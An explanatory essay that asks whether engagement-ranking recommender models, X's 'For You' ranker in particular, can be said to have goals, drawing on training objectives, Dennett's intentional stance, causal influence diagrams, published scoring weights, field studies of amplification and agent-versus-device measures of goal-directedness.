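# Whether an engagement-ranking model can be said to have goals

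## What an engagement-ranking model does and what having a goal could mean

Social media and video platforms choose what each user sees with recommender systems, programs that select and order items from a large stock. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) defines the task as producing a ranked list for one user at one moment from the record of past interactions, and notes that systems for short videos, music and news mostly optimise for clicks, watch time and repeat visits. The central part of such a system is an engagement-ranking model, a trained model that scores each item for a user by the responses it predicts the item will draw. People often say that these models want attention or manipulate their users. Whether that is literally true, a useful shorthand or a mistake depends partly on what the models do and partly on what having a goal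 requires.

A woman opens a video app most evenings, watches half an hour of clips of strangers quarrelling, and regrets it afterwards. The next evening the app serves her more quarrels. One friend says the algorithm wants her attention and has worked out how to get it. Another, who builds such systems, says that nothing in the app wants anything and that training on past viewing produced the pattern. A third says both are excusing the company, since people there chose to count minutes watched and knew roughly what they would get. The friends agree about what the app showed her but disagree about where the goal lies, and perhaps about whether there is one.

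### How a feed gets built

When the woman opens the app, a program first collects candidates, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand clips out of the millions on the platform. Some come from accounts she follows, others from what similar users watched. The ranking model takes each candidate together with what the platform has recorded about her and predicts several responses: the probability that she likes the clip, that she comments, that she watches to the end. A formula then combines the predictions into a single score. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum,

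score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is a predicted response and each w is a scoring weight, a number that fixes how much that response counts. People usually set the weights, as they do in X's published ranker. The app sorts the candidates by score and shows the top ones. (Scoring clips one at a time is a shortcut. A hundred candidates have more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and no system compares them all.)

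The choice of weights can change which clip ranks first. In a made-up example, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment for clip A, and 6% and 3% for clip B. If likes and comments each count for 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A goes on top. If someone at the company decides that a comment is worth ten likes, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.36, so B goes on top, even though the model's predictions haven't changed.

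The app then logs what the user did with the clips she saw, and engineers use the log to update the model. Sometimes the company tries two versions on different groups of users and keeps the one with the better numbers. This cycle of showing, logging, updating and choosing is the training loop. The log holds responses only to what earlier versions showed, so nobody knows what the user would have done with the cello lessons that the app never offered her.

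### What counts as success in training

Engineers can train the model in several ways, and the differences matter for any talk of goals.

In supervised learning, the model is trained on logged examples to predict what the user did as closely as possible. A common measure, log loss, gives a forecast p a penalty of −ln p if the user clicked and −ln(1 − p) if she did not. A forecast of 2% for a clip she ignored gets a penalty of about 0.02, and so does a forecast of 98% for a clip she clicked. This training therefore doesn't favour clicks over non-clicks. The preference for clicks comes in afterwards, when the formula puts clips with high forecasts on top. Training also has no horizon (a span of future responses that it counts), because each update treats the log as a fixed record of the past.

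A bandit system (the name comes from slot machines) learns by choosing an item to show, observing the user's response, and adjusting its policy, the rule that maps what it observes about a user to what it shows. Here the response itself is the measure of success, so a click is better than no click. The system also has to show some items of uncertain appeal to learn how users respond to them. Researchers call such a system myopic because it considers only the immediate response to an item, not how the item affects the user's habits the following week.

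Reinforcement learning stretches the horizon. The designers attach a number, the reward, to each response, and success is a running total that usually gives later rewards less weight:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with γ somewhere between 0 and 1. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the maximising of such a total as the field's standard picture of an agent's goal. Set γ to 0 and only the immediate response is left, which is the bandit's case again.

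Suppose a calm clip gets a woman to watch for ten minutes tonight and leaves her as she was, so she watches for another ten tomorrow. A quarrel clip gets her to watch for only eight minutes tonight but leaves her restless, and she watches for fourteen tomorrow. A bandit system that has learned these numbers shows the calm clip because it counts only tonight's minutes. A reinforcement learner with a discount factor γ of 0.9 also counts tomorrow's minutes, multiplied by 0.9. It shows the quarrel clip because 8 + 12.6 = 20.6 is more than 10 + 9 = 19. It would do the same for any γ above 0.5.

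All of these methods could fill her feed with quarrels. A supervised model will rank the clips high if she reliably clicks on them, and that is the end of the story. But only in reinforcement learning does the training objective itself pay for changing her. (A company that picks between model versions by monthly visits may bring the longer horizon back in by another door.)

### The objective, the tendency and the purpose

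Each friend has hold of something that people call "the goal", and much of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between them.

The training objective is the quantity that the updates improve, which may be log loss, the immediate reward or a discounted total of rewards. It is easy to find because engineers wrote it down, but it is less informative than it looks. For example, doubling every scoring weight leaves every feed unchanged. Abel and Ho make the general point that a reward of 7 means nothing alone, and that two reward functions have the same meaning if they rank the possible policies in the same order.

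The friend who blames the algorithm is talking about a learned tendency, the outcome that the trained model's behaviour leans towards, including in situations that the training data did not cover. This tendency can differ from the training objective. For example, a model trained on watch time might learn that long videos from familiar channels do well. If long videos stop holding people's attention, the model will still favour them until someone retrains it, even though doing so no longer increases watch time.

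The people who built the model also have a purpose, which might be revenue, growth, contented users, or some mix of these. Edelson argues in *A new framework for understanding algorithmic feeds and how to fix them* that companies' business models drive feed designers' choices. Korinek and Balwit (2022) imagine, in *Aligned with Whom?*, a developer called Mark who builds a recommender to maximise engagement, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system harms everyone else while following its instructions and doing what its operator wants. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of social alignment, as opposed to direct alignment, which concerns only whether a system serves its operator.

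A model can also fail to serve the purpose its company intended. In Korinek and Balwit's account of delegation, people have to work out what they want, convey it to the system, and rely on the system to turn it into the right actions, and errors can occur at any of these steps. So a company's plans and its training objective are both evidence of what the trained model tends to do, but neither is conclusive.

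### Criteria for having a goal

Behavioural criteria look at what a system does when conditions change. They owe a good deal to cybernetics, the study of control by feedback. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recounts, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow located goal-directedness in a system's capacity to sense a gap between its present state and a target and to act to reduce it. On this view, reaching an outcome once proves little; the system has to keep reaching it when the obstacles move. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a language model that steered through small grid mazes. Its performance showed no statistically significant change when they reflected, rotated or transposed a maze, or swapped start and finish. But when they added a useless key, the model picked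 it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. Even a fairly clear case of pursuing a goal therefore includes pulls towards other things. A system that fails may also lack the ability rather than the goal. Finally, the same behaviour can fit both narrow and broad descriptions of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse that may want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. For a feed, the candidate goals would be clicks, minutes, and the user's return tomorrow, which on most days rise and fall together.

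*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is impractical except for trivial predictions, such as that an unplugged machine will do nothing. Taking the design stance means assuming that the machine runs as designed and following its program step by step. Taking the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term, means treating the machine as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and expecting it to make the best move. Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, and that treating them as rational opponents worked instead. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) adds that if the intentional stance reliably yields many predictions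 about a thing's behaviour, that thing really does have beliefs. Its simplest example is a thermostat, which "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it warmer.

This standard could let us attribute goals to everything. We might say that a lectern "wants" to stay at the centre of the civilised world, and it does stay put. Dennett answers that attributing this desire to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything we did not already know. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks for a kind of unity among behaviours. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many triggers, and a physiological account would probably not reveal what those behaviours have in common. A simple thermostat has one trigger and one response, so by that standard saying that it wants something adds little to the wiring diagram. For a feed, the question is whether saying "it wants the user's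 attention" helps us predict anything that "it sorts by weighted score" does not.

Mechanistic criteria concern the inside of the system. It has a goal, on this approach, if some internal state stands for an outcome and steers its choices towards that outcome. Abel and Ho add that goals combine with knowledge: someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. They point to an experiment with rats in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops going to the old spot gives evidence of a goal; one that keeps going there may have only a habit. Researchers can also look inside a network directly, with probes, small classifiers that try to read some quantity off its internal activity. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map from their language model, including its own position and the target's. But a network can hold information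 that has no effect on its choices, so finding a represented goal also takes an intervention: change the state and see whether the choices follow. (A more demanding idea, in which the network runs its own search for ways to meet an objective, goes by the name of mesa-optimisation.)

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and had a separate classifier guess the task from the raw weights. It did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take indefinitely many internal forms, although they allow that the result may be partly due to the classifiers they used, and raw weights are especially hard for a classifier to interpret. They also claim, more broadly, that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one measures only how well some formal model fits a system.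 Dennett also ties belief to an observer's predictive strategy, but he holds that while adopting the strategy is optional, how well it then predicts is a matter of fact. His view seems better, at least for rankers, because people can check the predictions against logs.

### Drawing the incentives

Before looking for a goal in a particular model, it helps to know what the model could gain by influencing people. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams for this. Such a diagram is a graph of cause and effect with marked nodes for decisions, for utilities (the quantities to maximise) and for everything else. Arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision shows what information is available at that point. Their recommender example comes to this:

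- original opinions → model of the user → posts shown
- original opinions → changed opinions
- posts shown → changed opinions → clicks
- posts shown → clicks

In the diagram, the choice of posts is the decision and clicks are the utility. A diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility. One such path runs through the user's changed opinions, so shifting those opinions could be a means to more clicks. For instance, a user in a more emotional state may be easier to predict. The method needs no numbers, so it cannot distinguish a strong incentive from a weak one.

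The time horizon determines whether the causal diagram has the crucial arrow from users' opinions to the clicks being maximised. In *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), the system maximises clicks over a window of time, and opinions that shift early in the window affect later clicks. If the window covers only the response to a single post, later changes of opinion no longer affect anything the training objective includes.

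Everitt and colleagues also propose a repair for longer windows. They would reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, which removes the path through changed opinions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) questions whether this works. If engineers build the separate model from ordinary logs, people's reactions to recommended posts have already shaped it, and a policy trained against it will still depend on how posts change people. Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warn that the predictor must leave out the effects of earlier posts, and suggest training it to predict how each post would do if offered alone. The same diagram can therefore describe a safe or an unsafe system, depending on how the click predictor was trained.

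### Strategy or side-effect

A model has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so would raise its measured performance. But it may never learn that behavior, so *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes between having an incentive and acting on it.

For the quarrel clips to be part of a persistent manipulative strategy, they would have to change what the woman tends to choose, and that change would have to raise the responses that training counts. Both could happen by accident, so the policy would also have to show her the clips because of that change, and keep producing the change across sessions, by other means if someone blocked the usual ones. If moderators removed the quarrels, for example, the policy would replace them with other agitating material because of its effect on later viewing. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*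 (2021) studies policies of roughly this kind, using influence diagrams that cover several rounds of recommendation.

The word "because" is hard to interpret there, but Kenton and colleagues offer a usable reading. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. Suppose quarrel clips stopped making the woman more responsive the next day, while her response tonight stayed the same. A policy that relied on the next-day effect would drop the clips. If the feed kept showing them, the change in her was a side effect of choosing clips to increase tonight's viewing time, though it may harm her just as much.

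Another useful sign is that the ranker gives up engagement now for more later. In the two-evening example, showing the quarrel clip loses two minutes tonight and gains four tomorrow, a trade that a myopic ranker with accurate estimates would not make. If quarrel clips also bring in the most minutes tonight, the strategy and side-effect explanations predict the same feed, and only an experiment can distinguish them.

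The result of such an experiment depends on which system is being tested. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so by their definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built a different one if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most policies from reinforcement learning, because a policy is frozen once training stops and only retraining would produce a different one. A deployed ranker is harder to classify because its inputs typically include the user's recent history. If the woman stops clicking on quarrels, their scores can fall within the hour without any retraining. The ranker has then responded to a change in her, but it may not respond to a change in what the clips do to her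 until it is retrained or somebody at the company notices.

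## X's "For You" ranker, a predictor with its objective written outside it

X's default feed, "For You", depends on a ranker of this kind. Outsiders can examine this ranker more closely than any other. No other major social network has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The company, then called Twitter, first published parts of its code in March 2023. In January 2026 it published a rewritten system in a new repository, which it updated in May and August.

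### From a pool of posts to a score

X (2026) describes the new system in the repository's README. A program called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies the ones from accounts the user follows. To find posts from other accounts, one network turns the user's features and past engagement into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, the candidate pool contains a few thousand posts, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown to the user.

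X scores posts with Phoenix, a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) adapted from the open release of its Grok-1 model. For each candidate post, Phoenix estimates the separate probabilities of different responses, based on what the user has liked, replied to and shared. The README lists fifteen of these probabilities. Eleven are for responses that X welcomes, such as liking, replying to, reposting or pausing to look at the post, or following the author. The other four are for marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. By August the number of predictions had grown to about sixty, including how many seconds the user will spend looking.

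A separate piece of code, the weighted scorer, then computes the weighted sum. Unwelcome responses have negative weights, so a post likely to get its author blocked ranks lower.

Phoenix scores each candidate post independently of the others. A transformer normally lets every item in its input draw on every other item through a mechanism called attention. X masks part of this mechanism so that each candidate can draw on the user's history and on itself, but not on other candidates. X calls this candidate isolation, and uses it so that a post's score doesn't depend on the rest of the batch and can be stored and reused. JOPR found that the system keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and that refreshing the feed within that time can skip Phoenix.

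Because Phoenix scores each post in isolation, it also can't exploit the effect one post has on responses to the next. For example, if an angry post got more replies when it came straight after a soothing one, a ranker would have to evaluate the two together to take advantage of that.

The isolation ends where Phoenix ends, though. Later steps do compare posts, following rules that people wrote. An author's first post in the feed keeps its full score, and the ones after it are multiplied by

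0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of that author's posts already placed, which gives 62.5% for the second and 43.75% for the third. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. A last step reshuffles the top of the list so that similar posts don't crowd together. X says in the README that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, and that may be true of what goes into Phoenix. But there is plenty of hand-engineering in what happens to the numbers that come out.

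### What X published and what it withheld

The 2023 release included the form of the score and some of its weights, but not the trained network or the data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* calls the formula the most important thing the company revealed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that a reply counted for 13.5, a retweet for 1 and a like for 0.5.

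Later releases disclosed less for a while. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished timeline in the older repository and traced each decision back until it depended on something X had not released. In the September 2025 version, they found 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0. These are placeholders that X overrides with its real values when the system runs. Used as written, they would give every post the same score. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the new repository, which at first also lacked the real weights.

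| Release | Scoring weights | Trained ranking network |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | main values published | withheld |
| September 2025 | 30 placeholders, all 0.0 | withheld |
| January 2026 | no values | withheld |
| May 2026 | no values | a "mini" Phoenix with two layers |
| August 2026 | working values published | training code and small configurations, but not the live network |

The mini model was enough to run the whole process on a sample of posts. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale called it a toy and guessed that the production model is at least ten times larger in every dimension.

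The release of 13 August 2026 disclosed much more. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists the weights. A like counts for 0.5, a repost for 1, following the author for 4, a reply or a quote for 5, and copying the post's link for 20. Blocking the author counts for −31.2, "not interested" for −43.2, muting for −58.8 and a report for −234.

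Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch, in remarks carried by Slashdot, that people could now run the ranker themselves outside the company. That is true in a limited sense. X gave outside researchers early access, and according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), they managed to train and run Phoenix on their own. But a copy that someone else trains isn't the network that ranks the feed, and *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists Phoenix's live trained weights among the things X held back. The guide is weak evidence by itself, but it fits Antipov's account that X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for experiments. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X also held back the Grok systems that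 predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them.

So outsiders now have the working scoring weights but not the full-size trained network. They also can't confirm that X runs the published code, a general limit of such releases that Bekavac and Mayer point out. If the objective sits in the scoring weights, outsiders can see it, but if something like a goal has formed inside the production network, nobody outside X can look for it.

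### Where a goal could sit

Phoenix itself is a poor candidate for having goals, because its training favours accurate forecasts rather than clicks. Li and Gao similarly treat estimating how people will react as a forecasting task and deciding what each reaction is worth as a judgment by the platform.

The weighted scorer is a better candidate for having a goal, since it uses forecasts to rank some posts above others. But it is a short piece of arithmetic that treats a reply differently from a report only because people assigned them different weights. If the scorer has a goal, it has one roughly in the sense that a shopping list does, as a record of what people want.

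The weights are also hard to read as a statement of what X values. After the August release, people divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. The developers corrected this in a code comment the next day. The ranker multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will act, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. With invented but plausible figures, a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, and a 0.01% chance of a report subtracts about 0.023. Each weight therefore combines how much X cares about a response with a correction for how rare the response is, and the file doesn't separate the two.

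The fifteen forecasts in the README all concern what a user does with the post in front of her. Nothing in a single scoring pass predicts how seeing the post will change her, such as whether she will be easier to provoke next week. Following the author comes closest to an exception, because a follow changes which posts the system collects for her later. The system still counts the follow as an immediate action, but the people who gave it a weight of 4 presumably considered its later effects, so the score may slightly reflect them.

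This makes some common descriptions of the feed too strong. In January 2026, an expert quoted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argued that X's owner, Elon Musk, need not order programmers to build in a political slant, because the AI has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Phoenix may well have learned that some users respond to angry posts. But the README's fifteen predictions don't include whether users stay or come back, so the network could rank angry posts highly without representing that anger keeps users on the platform.

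The intentional stance adds little here either. Someone who says that the feed "wants" people to copy links will correctly predict that posts likely to have their links copied do well. She could make the same prediction from the weight of 20 in the configuration file, which also shows how much link copying counts relative to other actions.

### The devaluation test

Animal psychologists can test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome or out of habit. Usually, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the lever, makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and puts the rat back. No food arrives during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. If it presses less from the start, its pressing depended on how much it wanted the food. If it presses as much as before, the pressing was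 a habit that the earlier food had built up. The maze experiment that Abel and Ho describe is similar, but the experimenter moves the water instead of changing how much the animal wants it.

The whole ranking system, predictor and scorer together, passes the same test. The two clips from the earlier example can serve as posts, with the same invented numbers. Phoenix gives post A a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, and gives post B 0.06 and 0.03. If a reply is worth ten likes, B ranks first, by 0.36 to 0.20. Cutting the reply weight to 1 devalues replies and puts A first on the next request, by 0.11 to 0.09, with no retraining and no change in user behavior. The order flips at a reply weight of exactly 2.

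Phoenix alone does not respond to the change. It outputs 0.10, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.03 both before and after it. This is not quite the same as the habitual rat's failure, because Phoenix was never choosing between the posts and so has no behaviour that the value of a reply could control.

X has in effect tried a version of this on its users. A reply was worth 27 likes in the 2023 weights and is worth 10 in the August 2026 weights, the ratio the example started with. That cut would leave B ahead of A, but it would reverse other pairs. Suppose one post has a 0.30 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, and another has chances of 0.10 and 0.02. Measured in likes, the second post wins under the old ratio by 0.64 to 0.57, and the first wins under the new one by 0.40 to 0.30. But X also replaced the whole ranking network between the two releases, so nobody can isolate the effect of the new weight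 in the real feed.

Suppose X had instead trained a single network to output the final score, with a reply counted as ten likes. It would score A at 0.20 and B at 0.36 and produce the same feed. If the company then decided that replies were worth less, this network would keep ranking B first until engineers retrained it, so it would fail the test, like the rat that keeps pressing. The test thus gives opposite results for two systems that no user could tell apart, depending on whether the engineers found it convenient to keep the weights in a separate file.

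There is a decent case that the ranker's pass should count even though people edit its weights by hand. The experimenter also changes the rat's valuation from outside, by feeding it, and the rat's result still counts. The test is whether behaviour depends on a value that can change separately from what the animal has learned about levers, and in X's system it plainly does. A reply weight of 10 is even a rather good example of the kind of internal state that the mechanistic criteria require.

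The case against is that the fed rat presses less because its own hunger has fallen, and X's ranker can't change its behavior in this way. If replies became worthless to the company because bots were writing most of them, the ranker would keep promoting posts that draw replies until a person noticed and edited the file. The ranker therefore passes the test when the reply weight loses its value, but when the reply itself does, only the ranker and its staff together pass. A thermostat is in the same position, since it responds at once when someone turns the dial but can't decide that the room should be cooler.

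The pass should probably count as weak evidence of a goal, and only for the combined system. It shows that a value people can replace governs the feed's order, and where that value is. That is about as much of a goal as the thermostat has. The pass doesn't support the idea that the network wants replies.

The ranker also does worse when the world changes, as when the experimenter moves the water, than when the weights change. It adjusts at once to a new weight on replies, but only gradually to a change in how likely people are to reply. Suppose X let only paying subscribers reply. Non-subscribers' true chance of replying to post B would drop to zero, but Phoenix would keep predicting about 0.03 until their recent histories or retraining lowered the number.

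### What field studies measured

Several studies suggest that a predictor with fixed weights can have harmful effects on a feed. The earliest of them predate Phoenix, but they are still relevant because the older ranker also added up weighted predictions.

Milli and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked timeline with the first ten in a chronological one, and asked the user about the tweets. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer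 those tweets to the chronological ones. When the researchers re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, angry and hostile material declined, but users may have been shown more content from their own side.

A predictor and a scorer with fixed weights are enough to explain why the ranker promotes infuriating tweets, even if neither aims to make people angry. If people reply to tweets that infuriate them, an accurate predictor gives those tweets a high chance of a reply, and a scorer that weights replies heavily ranks them higher. Whether the user is glad to have seen a tweet affects the score only if she presses a button to say she isn't, which people rarely do.

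Some of what Milli and colleagues found may not come from the predictor. Musk's account gained far more from the engagement timeline than any other, with a difference of 1,236 between the two timelines. The next account gained 144, while Reuters lost 518 and the *New York Times* lost 394. News organisations post all day, so they probably take up more of a chronological feed than users' interest in them would justify. Musk's lead could reflect a great deal of real engagement. But Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code also multiplied the scores of authors who paid for a blue checkmark, by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. That rule doesn't require learning, and comparing the timelines can't separate its effect from the predictor's.

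Synthetic accounts make it possible to take the user's psychology almost entirely out of the picture. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), the researchers ran 1,120 of them on X during the 2024 US election and compared the "For You" feed with the chronological "Following" feed. "For You" contained 39.2% more toxic content and 32.3% more polarising content. No person sat behind these accounts whose tastes the feed could have reshaped, so the amplification can't have depended on changing the account holder. (The ranker had learned from real people, of course, and earlier feeds may have changed them.)

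Oddly, accounts with a left-leaning profile got 80.3% more toxic content, while there was no significant difference for right-leaning accounts. A predictor might produce that gap if left-leaning users were especially likely to respond to toxic posts. The audit also found that "For You" amplified right-leaning content for every type of account, which looks more like a general tilt than personal tailoring. That tilt might come from the kinds of posts that draw responses across the platform, from boosts for certain authors, or from a decision by someone at X. A fixed predictor is enough to explain these results, but it isn't the only possible explanation.

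Li and Gao tested the idea more directly by building such a predictor. They trained a copy of the 2023 ranking network on tweets from the 2024 election and ran it in a simulation in which users never changed and the network learned nothing further. Using this fixed network and a weighted sum, the simulation came close to the real division of attention between reliable and unreliable sources. Low-credibility sources received 22.1% of the simulated exposure, against 20.6% of impressions on the real platform. The match is encouraging because Li and Gao had tuned the simulation to reply counts, not impressions. The simulation was less accurate about how concentrated exposure was, with the top tenth of tweets receiving 82.5% of it, against 98.1% in reality.

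They then changed the scoring rule without changing the network. Retuning the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to the rest, and sometimes increased it. A formula that held a tweet back until its predicted replies and quotes reached a threshold did help. In a plain sum, enough expected likes can make up for a lack of expected replies. This favors low-credibility tweets, which got 33.0% of their engagement from replies, compared with 46.4% for high-credibility tweets with the same total engagement. So the scorer's designers make a consequential choice when they decide to add the predictions together, before they set any weights.

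The hardest result for the "mere predictor" view comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a randomised experiment published in *Nature* in 2026. In 2023 the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 active users in the United States to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and made some of their political views more conservative, including their policy priorities and their opinions about the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. It did not significantly change which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in the opposite direction.

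This is a real and lasting change in users, which is what people tend to have in mind when they say that an algorithm manipulates people. The researchers offer a mundane explanation for the lopsided result, even though it looks especially sinister. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, some people followed those activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed consists of posts from accounts the user follows, so by then it carried much of the same material.

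A predictor with fixed weights can do all of that. It forecasts that a user will respond to an activist's post or follow the activist, and the scorer ranks the post near the top because it counts those immediate responses. The user's opinions then shift, but no term in the scorer's sum measures that change. The shift is a side effect, in the previous section's sense, of choosing posts for their immediate responses, though a significant one because it affects the politics of a few million people.

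These studies compared the algorithm with no algorithm, or one scoring rule with another. None compared a feed that gains responses by changing its users with one that doesn't, so none looked for the telltale sign of giving up responses now to get more later. X's scoring code has no step that could make that trade. The company could still favor longer-term responses when it chooses between versions of Phoenix, and neither the published formula nor an experiment that switches the feed on and off would reveal this.

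## A two-post ranker and the measurement of goal-directedness from behaviour

Saying that X's feed "wants" people to copy links adds nothing to what we can predict from its configuration file. That conclusion is a judgement, and it was easy to reach because X had published the file. Several researchers have tried to replace such judgements with calculations based on a system's behaviour. Their methods are easiest to follow on a ranker small enough to work out by hand.

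Suppose a ranker receives two posts at a time, one on the left and one on the right, and shows the user one of them. In every pair, the user is more likely to click on one post than the other, say with a probability of 10% rather than 6%. An observer sees the pairs and the ranker's choices but not its code, and wants to know how well "it is trying to get clicks" explains those choices.

### Agent or device

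Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two families of explanations. A device hypothesis states directly what the system does in response to each input. An agent hypothesis names something that the system tries to maximise and derives its behaviour from that. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to the observed record, and averaging over a family, with weights for how plausible its members were beforehand, gives the family's own probability, M. The two families start with equal odds, so Bayes' rule gives

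P(agent | record) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

A system can be entirely reactive and still count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well just by mapping each position to a move. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short. A falling stone is better described mechanically, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground doesn't.

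The experiments used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which allows about 10¹⁴ different deterministic rules. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route. Both families allowed for errors. The table gives each explanation's score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the record, so lower is better.

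| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of 6.9, as in the second row, means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. An onlooker might well say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but a short reactive rule explains its behaviour much better. The goal-switcher counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, its score as an agent was 92.1 (lower is better), and the device explanation would have scored better.

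On the random walk, both families did worse than guessing each of the four moves with equal probability, which would have given a loss of 138.6. The method still gave a 92% probability of a device because it has no option for "neither".

The probability that the two-post ranker is an agent depends on how the observer describes its choices. Suppose the ranker sees ten pairs, with the more clickable post on the left in five and on the right in five, and always shows the more clickable post. If the observer records each choice as "left" or "right", a device needs one rule for pairs with the more clickable post on the left and another for pairs with it on the right. When every error rate is equally likely beforehand, five identical choices have a probability of 1/6, so the device family gives the record a probability of 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The agent family has only one unknown, how reliably the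 ranker picks the more clickable post, and gives the ten choices a probability of 1/11. If the two families are equally likely beforehand, the probability of an agent is 36/47, or about 77%. With a hundred pairs split the same way, it rises to 96%.

If the observer instead records each choice as "showed the higher-scored post" or "showed the lower-scored post", the device needs only one rule, and the device family assigns the record a probability of 1/11, the same as the agent family. The probability that the ranker is an agent is exactly 50%, and it stays there however many pairs the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as similarly balanced between the rule "heat when it's cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

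An engineer who knows that the ranker sorts by score would use the second description, and a user who only sees posts might use the first. Neither is mistaken. What talk of goals adds depends on what the speaker already knows. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post critical of Dennett, makes a related complaint about his lectern example. It argues that attributing desires to a lectern adds nothing to our predictions only because we can already predict what lecterns do without them.

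Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict about agency depends on prior decisions about where the system ends, which variables could be causes of its actions, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, if the observer is willing to count that behaviour as pursuing a goal. In X's ranker, Phoenix alone is a forecaster, but a system that also includes the weighted scorer orders posts. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers could choose the frame that predicts or explains best, but they leave open whether that principle or some other is defensible.

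### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

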